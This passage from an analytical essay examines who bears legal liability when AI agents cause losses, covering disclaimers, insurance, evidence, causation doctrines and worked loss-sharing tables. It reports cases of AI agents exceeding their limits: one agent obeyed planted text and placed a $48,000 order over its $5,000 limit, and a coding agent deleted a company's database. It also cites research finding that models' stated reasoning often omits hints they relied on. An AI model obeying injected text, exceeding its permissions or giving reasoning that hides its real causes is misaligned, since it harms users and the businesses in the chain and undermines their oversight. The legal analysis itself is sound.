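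A warning can also be evidence that a company took care. IMDA notes that disclosing a product's limits lets others in the chain divide responsibility among themselves. A user who is warned that a particular token can delete live data knows to secure that token, but can't act on a general statement that agents sometimes behave unexpectedly. Such a statement may even hurt the company by showing that it knew its product might misbehave and released it without stronger safeguards.

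### The German ruling on Google's summaries

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries shown with its search results. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports that the court rejected the arguments that users can check the summaries for themselves and that people generally know not to trust AI output blindly. The judges regarded the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

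Telling users to check an AI's output is especially weak protection for a person harmed by a false statement about them. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario because an AI summary wrongly identified him as a sex offender. He could not have protected himself by checking, since the damage came from what other people read. A customer who reads a false statement may also have no reason to doubt it. The tribunal that ruled against Air Canada did not expect a passenger to check one part of the airline's website against another.

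Schneier, a security technologist, would apply the same principle to actions. A company is bound by a contract that its human agent signs, and he argues that it should also be bound when the agent is software. Otherwise companies would have a reason to replace people with AI just to avoid paying for mistakes.

The court's reason for rejecting the "users can check" argument applies even more strongly to actions. A reader can check a summary before relying on it, but the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, which gave nobody a chance to check. The idea that AI output is part of a company's own business also fits a deployer, such as a shop that lets an AI agent deal with its customers.

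The reasoning in the ruling on Google's search summaries is less suited to a company that supplies an AI agent for other people to use. Google decides to publish a summary above its search results, but the user decides to send a purchasing agent shopping, so the supplier could say that the order was an expression of the user's business. The user has also agreed to take responsibility, which the subject of a false summary never did. The ruling comes from one German court, and Schneier himself leaves open whether it will stand.

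### Where disclaimers should stop

If every company in a delegation chain disclaims responsibility, the loss falls on the person who cannot pass it on. Members of IMDA's working group asked whether disclaimers should "stop" at some point, so that a company could not escape responsibility for a bad outcome merely by having warned that it was possible. They were most concerned about consumers, who are badly placed to understand or prevent the risk. The group did not settle where that point should be. For now, it thought companies should describe what their agents can and cannot do in language users understand, and developers should not advertise reliability while disclaiming it in the small print.

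The group expected the burden to fall mainly on end users, but where consumer law is strong, it may fall on a small business in the middle of the chain. Suppose Company Y is a start-up selling its assistant to British consumers. Y cannot exclude its duty of care towards them, and it cannot limit its liability to third parties at all. If a fault in the model caused the harm, the model developer's liability cap limits how much Y can recover from it, and Y may also have to indemnify the developer.

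Large AI companies have similar terms for other businesses that depend on them. Under xAI's agreement for companies that bundle its Grok models into their own products, end users have no contract with xAI, and the bundling company remains responsible to xAI for each of them. Under its terms of 3 June for merchants that send it product listings, OpenAI (2026) caps its liability at $1,000 and requires the merchants to indemnify it.

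IMDA suggests studying ways to help parties with little bargaining power, including simpler dispute procedures, legal presumptions that make fault easier to prove and rules for particular industries. These would mostly help people enforce rights they already have. They would not change a valid liability cap, so a small business would also need a limit on the liability its supplier can exclude.

### The case for leaving it to contract

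Defenders of these terms can reply that contracts let companies price risk. A developer that charges a few dollars for a model to carry out a task does not know whether it is sorting holiday photographs or paying a supplier. If the developer were liable for every loss, it would have to raise its prices for everyone, as under strict liability. The customer knows what is at stake and can set a spending limit, keep backups or buy insurance. Anthropic's consumer terms reflect this reasoning, since users accept that the company would not offer the service without the limits on its liability.

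A business can also try to buy more protection. In its agreement for businesses, OpenAI already accepts unlimited liability for gross negligence, and a large customer might negotiate a higher cap or an indemnity for harm that an agent causes. The price of that protection would give the developer a reason to make its agents safer.

The argument is convincing when two well-informed companies negotiate, but less so when a small firm clicks "I agree", because the firm cannot negotiate and has little idea how often an AI agent ignores a spending limit. The usual cap also depends on what the customer has paid for the software, which has little to do with the risk. A cheap AI agent with access to a large bank account can do far more damage than an expensive one that only drafts letters. Pricing also cannot justify leaving the loss with outsiders, who were not part of the bargain.

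### Insurance

A business left with a loss may be insured against it. Liability policies cover valid claims against the policyholder, and other policies cover the policyholder's own losses. Many older policies neither expressly cover nor expressly exclude AI risks, which insurers call "silent" cover.

In 2025 some insurers sought to exclude claims involving AI from their policies. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted what it called an "absolute" exclusion for policies covering company directors and professional mistakes. It excludes claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and Berkley had asked American regulators to let them offer policies with AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its own.

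In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. The forms define generative AI by its ability to create content such as text, images or code. Because an AI agent gives its commands as text or code, an insurer could argue that the exclusion applies to a deletion or a purchase as well as a false statement. A policyholder would reply that the exclusion was meant for harmful content, and that the command caused damage only by making another system act.

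Insurers worry most about many claims at once. If a popular model develops a fault, thousands of customers may suffer losses on the same day, whereas house fires mostly happen independently. An executive at the insurance broker Aon has said that the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not an AI agent's mistake that caused 10,000 losses at the same time.

Other companies have begun to insure the same risk. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London that covers losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded in San Francisco, offers insurance for AI agents and tests them against a safety standard called AIUC-1. If insurers charge less to cover well-tested agents, makers have a reason to run the tests, but insurers first need enough data to tell safe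 agents from dangerous ones.

In the purchasing example, a general liability policy would not cover the firm's $30,000 loss, because the firm lost its own money and nobody had claimed damages from it. Some crime policies cover a business when a fraudster deceives an employee into sending money. Here the software was deceived by planted text, so the firm's claim would depend on whether the policy required a person to be deceived. If the insurer did pay, it would normally take over the firm's right to sue the agent's supplier, and the cap in the firm's contract would limit the insurer's claim too.

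## Proving what went wrong and dividing the loss

Whether the firm or its insurer sues over the $30,000, the claimant must prove a case against each company separately, and showing that the AI made a mistake is not enough. In negligence, the claimant must prove that the company owed a duty of care, that it was careless and that the loss would not have happened without that carelessness.

Several companies can meet the last condition at once. In the purchasing example, the sourcing agent passed on the planted text, the model acted on it and the payment credential had no limit. If any of these facts had been different, the $48,000 order would not have gone through. It is difficult for the firm to prove these facts and then show that a careful company would have prevented them.

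Some members of IMDA's working group thought a claimant would find it nearly impossible to pinpoint what went wrong inside a model. An expert can read ordinary code, but a model's behaviour also depends on its training data, and nobody can say how many examples are enough to train one properly. Other members replied that courts already handle difficult evidence. A claimant can often avoid this problem by relying on a simpler failure outside the model, such as a missing filter or spending limit.

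### Who holds the records

| Holder | Records | What they help to prove |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | Instructions, spending settings, approvals | What the firm allowed, and how careful it was |
| Supplier of the purchasing agent | Standing instructions, text sent to the model, requests to tools | What the model read before it ordered |
| Model developer | Model version, test results, reports of earlier failures | Whether the developer knew that the model obeyed planted text |
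| Sourcing company | Pages its agent read, the reply it sent, filters in use | Where the text came from, and whether anyone checked for it |
| Ordering and payment services | Requests, credentials, times | What the purchasing agent ordered, and with whose credential |

The firm begins with little more than its own records. Courts in England and the United States can order the other side to hand over relevant documents, and American courts can also subpoena companies outside the case. But paying an expert to analyse several companies' logs could use up much of a $30,000 claim. The EU directive's presumptions would not help, because the directive does not cover the firm's kind of loss.

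A company may also delete its logs before anyone asks for them. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), a case about a seaman's hearing loss, the employer had failed to measure noise on its ships. The Court of Appeal therefore judged the seaman's evidence generously and the employer's critically. According to Mandagere, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thought courts might do the same if an application developer failed to record certain inputs it should have recorded.

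American federal courts give less help to a party whose opponent has lost electronic records. Their rules cover only records that a company should have kept because it expected a lawsuit, and judges can tell jurors to assume the lost records were unfavourable to the company only if it meant to deprive its opponent of them. Routine deletion before anyone complains normally carries no penalty. The firm should therefore ask every company in the chain, in writing, to keep its logs as soon as it discovers the order.

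### How far to trust a log

Most companies keep logs to fix bugs. Du and Chen (2026) point out in *Audita* that such logs do not establish who wrote an entry, what order the entries came in or whether any are missing. They propose that each AI agent sign its messages and cite the earlier messages it acted on. Several companies could then check the same record, and nobody could rewrite it unnoticed.

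A record that reveals tampering can still be incomplete. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating failures of AI agents, treats this as a basic limit of secure logging. Du and Chen's system can detect some missing messages, but it cannot detect influences outside the recorded channel. If the sourcing agent read the planted text on a web page and nobody saved the page, the log may show a strange reply but not its source. Surapani and colleagues explain that a signature proves that someone's key was used to approve a step, but not that a person intended the result.

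Companies can use AI models to search long logs for the decisive mistake, but the results are not yet reliable enough to settle a lawsuit. Du and Chen report that the best methods tested on an earlier benchmark, Who&When, named the right AI agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a method that finds the step more accurately than earlier ones, but finding the step remains much harder than finding the agent. American federal judges consider a method's error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence. An automated search may show an expert where to look, but the expert still has to check the finding against the original records.

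### The model's stated reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A court might take what Alice's assistant wrote before the hack as proof that it understood her instruction and overrode it.

An agent's written reasoning, like the PocketOS agent's "confession", may not describe what produced the action. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets three conditions for relying on such reasoning: the written steps must affect the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on them, and they must include every important cause. Researchers can test the first two by altering a step and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

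Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out causes of its answer by slipping a hint into a question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models mentioned relying on such hints less than 20% of the time. A planted instruction resembles a hint, so if a purchasing agent's reasoning doesn't mention the instruction, that is only weak evidence that it had no effect.

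A model's stated reasoning still has some value. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that such reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs the written steps to do the task. A court could reasonably use it as a lead, particularly if the tool requests match it, but should not treat it like a witness's account of their own motives.

### When nobody can repeat the run

An engineer would normally investigate a failure by running the program again. Du and Chen can replay a run exactly only if the model, its settings and its environment are all fixed. The server must also process each replay alone, because handling other requests at the same time can change rounding errors and therefore the output. Customers of a hosted model rarely have that much control, and the developer may have replaced the model before the trial.

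An expert can instead run the task many times with the planted text and many times without it. Let *p*₁ be the share of runs that produce the order with the text, and *p*₀ the share without it. The proportion of the orders in the first set that the text accounts for is then

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

Suppose the purchasing agent places the order in 40% of runs with the text and 1% without it. The text then accounts for 97.5% of the orders placed when it is present. If the figures were 40% and 30%, it would account for only 25%, which falls short of the civil standard of "more likely than not". To pass 50%, the text must more than double the chance of the order. Courts have sometimes used the same reasoning in cases about exposure to toxic substances.

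The calculation assumes that the test matches the original conditions and that the text never prevents an order the agent would otherwise have placed. It is also evidence about a type of run, not a record of the run in dispute. But a purchasing agent with a $5,000 limit should almost never place a $48,000 order unprompted, so the experiment could be persuasive here. Mandagere reports that the Taskforce expected expert experiments to fill some of the gaps in the evidence.

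### Inferring carelessness from the event

An accident can itself be evidence of carelessness. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He did not have to explain how it fell, because barrels do not usually fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless. Lawyers call this rule *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". Under the American Restatement, the evidence must also sufficiently rule out other responsible causes, including the claimant's own conduct.

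The firm would struggle to meet that condition against the sourcing company, because a stranger planted the text, another company's model followed it, and the firm itself set no limit on the credential.

The identity theft victims in Alice's case have a better argument, because they did nothing to cause the leak. They might cite *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), in which a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. California's Supreme Court allowed an inference of negligence against all the doctors and nurses who were in charge of him, since he had been unconscious and they knew what had happened. But those defendants had accepted responsibility for a patient, whereas Company Y and the model developer had no dealings with the victims. The inference is also weaker here because an AI agent may break into a server even when everyone took reasonable care.

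### When one of several careless companies caused the loss

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove whose gun it came from. The California court made each hunter prove that he was not the cause, and since neither could, both were liable. This rule is called alternative liability.

The rule from the hunters' case would help the firm if two sourcing companies had both carelessly passed on planted text and missing logs made it impossible to tell which message the purchasing agent obeyed. Suspecting that either the sourcing company or the developer had been careless would not be enough, because the victim in that case had proved that both hunters were at fault. Courts also normally expect the claimant to sue everyone who might have caused the harm.

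English courts have a related exception for some diseases. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers carelessly exposed them to it. Scientists could not identify which exposure was responsible, so the House of Lords accepted proof that each employer had materially increased the risk. The Taskforce suggested that the opacity of AI might lead a court to depart from the usual approach to causation in a similar way. This would be a large extension, because judges have kept the exception narrow and missing logs are not a limit of scientific knowledge. The House of Lords later held that each defendant under this rule owed only a share of the damages, and Parliament reversed that only for mesothelioma.

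### Material contribution

The Taskforce also saw no reason why the rule on material contribution to damage could not apply to AI. Law firms describe the rule's test differently. Mishcon de Reya (2026) says it covers contributions that were neither necessary nor sufficient on their own. Mills & Reeve say it covers several wrongdoers contributing to a harm that would have happened anyway, so that no single contribution made the difference.

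The wording of the material contribution rule matters if two sourcing companies send the same planted instruction and either message would have triggered the order. Because each message was sufficient on its own, this case falls outside Mishcon's description of the rule but fits Mills & Reeve's. American law would probably treat both messages as causes. On the original facts, the firm does not need the rule because each failure was necessary. Material contribution also does not establish carelessness, so the firm must still prove a breach of duty.

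### Who pays which share

Once a court has found several parties at fault, it has to divide the loss. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the main American rules. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, while joint and several liability lets the claimant collect everything the defendants owe from any one of them. Some states use joint and several liability only for a defendant whose share passes a threshold, which is 60% in Pennsylvania. English courts normally hold wrongdoers who cause the same indivisible damage jointly and severally liable.

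A defendant that pays more than its share can seek contribution from the others. In England, the court orders a just and equitable amount under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. The defendant that paid, rather than the claimant, must then prove another company's responsibility, perhaps from logs it does not hold, and bears the loss if that company is insolvent.

Most American states also reduce the damages by the claimant's own share of fault, a rule called comparative fault. Many of them award nothing once that share reaches 50% or 51%, depending on the state. A few still bar a claimant who was even slightly careless. English courts reduce the damages by whatever amount they think just. Mills & Reeve report that non-commercial users of AI are less likely to be found negligent, which would help Alice more than the firm.

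No log can show what percentage of the loss each party should bear. Du and Chen score each cause by how many other facts would have to change before it made a difference. Two messages that were each enough to trigger the order would both score one half. In the purchasing example, the planted text, the obedient model and the unlimited credential would each score one, because removing any of them would have prevented the order. These scores are not shares of the loss, and American courts also weigh how risky each party's conduct was and what that party knew. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes judging the developer by how the system behaved when it was released and the user by what they did with a system of that kind.

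### Dividing the $30,000

Suppose the developer sells the purchasing agent directly to the firm for $100 a month, and its terms cap its liability at twelve months' fees, or $1,200. A court finds the firm 50% responsible for a $30,000 loss, the sourcing company 30% and the developer 20%. If the sourcing company and the developer are both liable and pay their shares in full, the firm bears $15,000. If the sourcing company is insolvent and the cap applies, the firm recovers only $1,200 and bears $28,800.

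| Circumstances | Firm bears | Sourcing company bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies pay in full | $15,000 | $9,000 | $6,000 |
| Developer capped, several liability | $19,800 | $9,000 | $1,200 |
| Developer capped, joint and several liability | $15,000 | $13,800 | $1,200 |
| Sourcing company insolvent, no cap, several liability | $24,000 | $0 | $6,000 |
| Sourcing company insolvent, no cap, its share reallocated | $21,429 | $0 | $8,571 |
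| Sourcing company insolvent, no cap, joint and several liability | $15,000 | $0 | $15,000 |
| Sourcing company insolvent, developer capped | $28,800 | $0 | $1,200 |

In the third row, the sourcing company pays the firm $15,000 and seeks contribution from the developer. Under the English Act, a cap that the firm and the developer agreed before the loss also limits that contribution, so the sourcing company gets back only $1,200.

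Some American rules reallocate an insolvent party's share among the other parties in proportion to their fault. Nguyen and colleagues cite a California case in which a claimant who was partly at fault also had to absorb some of that share. Here the firm and the developer would divide the missing $9,000 in the ratio 50 to 20, adding $6,429 to the firm's $15,000 and $2,571 to the developer's $6,000. With the cap in place, reallocation changes nothing, because the developer still pays only $1,200.

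These sums assume that the firm has already cleared several hurdles:

- The order binds the firm, and neither the seller nor the bank has to refund it.
- The sourcing company owed the firm a duty of care over a purely financial loss.
- The firm has proved that both companies breached a duty and that each breach caused the loss.
- The developer's terms do not exclude the loss altogether.
- The court applies percentages to the claim against the developer, although American courts often do not reduce damages for breach of contract because the claimant was careless.
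- The firm's 50% share does not bar its claim, as it would in some states.

The shares also leave out whoever planted the text. Some states let jurors assign fault to a person who is not in court. If they gave that person 40% and reduced the other shares in proportion, the firm would have 30%, the sourcing company 18% and the developer 12%. Under several liability, the firm could collect only $9,000 and would bear the remaining $21,000. Under the Restatement, a company that failed to protect the claimant from a specific deliberate wrong would also be liable for the wrongdoer's share, which would avoid part of this result.

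### Where jurors put the AI's share

American jurors often decide these percentages, and they may want to blame the software. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 people in the United States to divide fault in short scenarios about harm from generative AI. About 36% gave the AI system some of the blame in at least one scenario. The researchers then explained that the system could not bear legal fault and asked for a new division.

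In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share of the blame moved to the victim or the user. Much of this happened because everyone's share grew in proportion, but in 27% of the answers the victim or user took on more than that would explain. The result is a warning for the firm, which is both the user and the victim, although the participants were reading short stories online and had not heard evidence and argued over it as a jury would.

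Suppose jurors first gave the firm 40%, the sourcing company 24%, the developer 16% and the AI 20%. Removing the AI's share and rescaling the others gives the 50%, 30% and 20% used above. If the developer had absorbed the AI's whole share, the firm would have stayed at 40% and borne $12,000 instead of $15,000. Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI carelessly, which would protect a victim from some of the effects of shifted blame.

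### Making the party in control answer for the risk

Each party's percentage of the loss would be easier to predict if the law specified in advance who was responsible for what. Zhang and Xu's *Delegation Rights* (1 July 2026) proposes certifying AI agents that operate inside their users' accounts on online platforms. A platform could not refuse a certified agent merely because it was automated. The proposal divides responsibility as follows:

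| Party | Main responsibilities |
|---|---|
| Agent provider | Actions outside the permitted scope, unsafe automation, privacy breaches, missing logs, misleading claims of compliance, ignoring limits or withdrawn permission |
| Host platform | Arbitrary exclusion of certified agents, favouring its own services, rejecting valid permission, unexplained refusals, careless login or interface security |
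| Account holder | Deliberately authorising a malicious agent, giving fraudulent instructions, using an agent unlawfully, knowingly overriding required warnings |
| Independent certifier | Grossly careless or corrupt reviews, conflicts of interest, outdated standards, ignoring its own procedures |

Zhang and Xu argue that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to "prevent, monitor, or control" the risk, which resembles a common argument for strict liability. Their economic model does not prove that this is the best liability rule, and they present the table as one possible division of responsibility.

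The table and the principle can lead to different results. The $48,000 order was outside the permitted scope, so the table points to the company that provided the purchasing agent. The firm was at most careless with its payment credential, and in the table account holders are responsible mainly for deliberate or knowing misconduct. Yet if the firm could easily have set a limit on that credential, it was well placed to prevent the loss. The table also has no row for the sourcing company, which supplied a reply to another company's agent, or for a separate model developer.

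The principle works better for dividing the loss between companies than for choosing one to pay all of it. A court would need to know which safeguards each company could have used, what they would have cost and who switched them off. Zhang and Xu would require agent providers to log permissions, access, times, user confirmations, unusual outcomes and systems' responses. A court would also need the text the model read, the model version and the settings available to the firm. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs only for systems it classes as high-risk, and an ordinary purchasing agent would probably not qualify.

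Yao proposes that a developer's duty of care should include keeping logs that are adequate for an investigation. A developer that failed to keep them would then be in breach, and an English court could resolve doubts about the missing evidence in the claimant's favour, as in *Keefe*. This would give the company that controls the records a reason to keep them, even when they might count against it.
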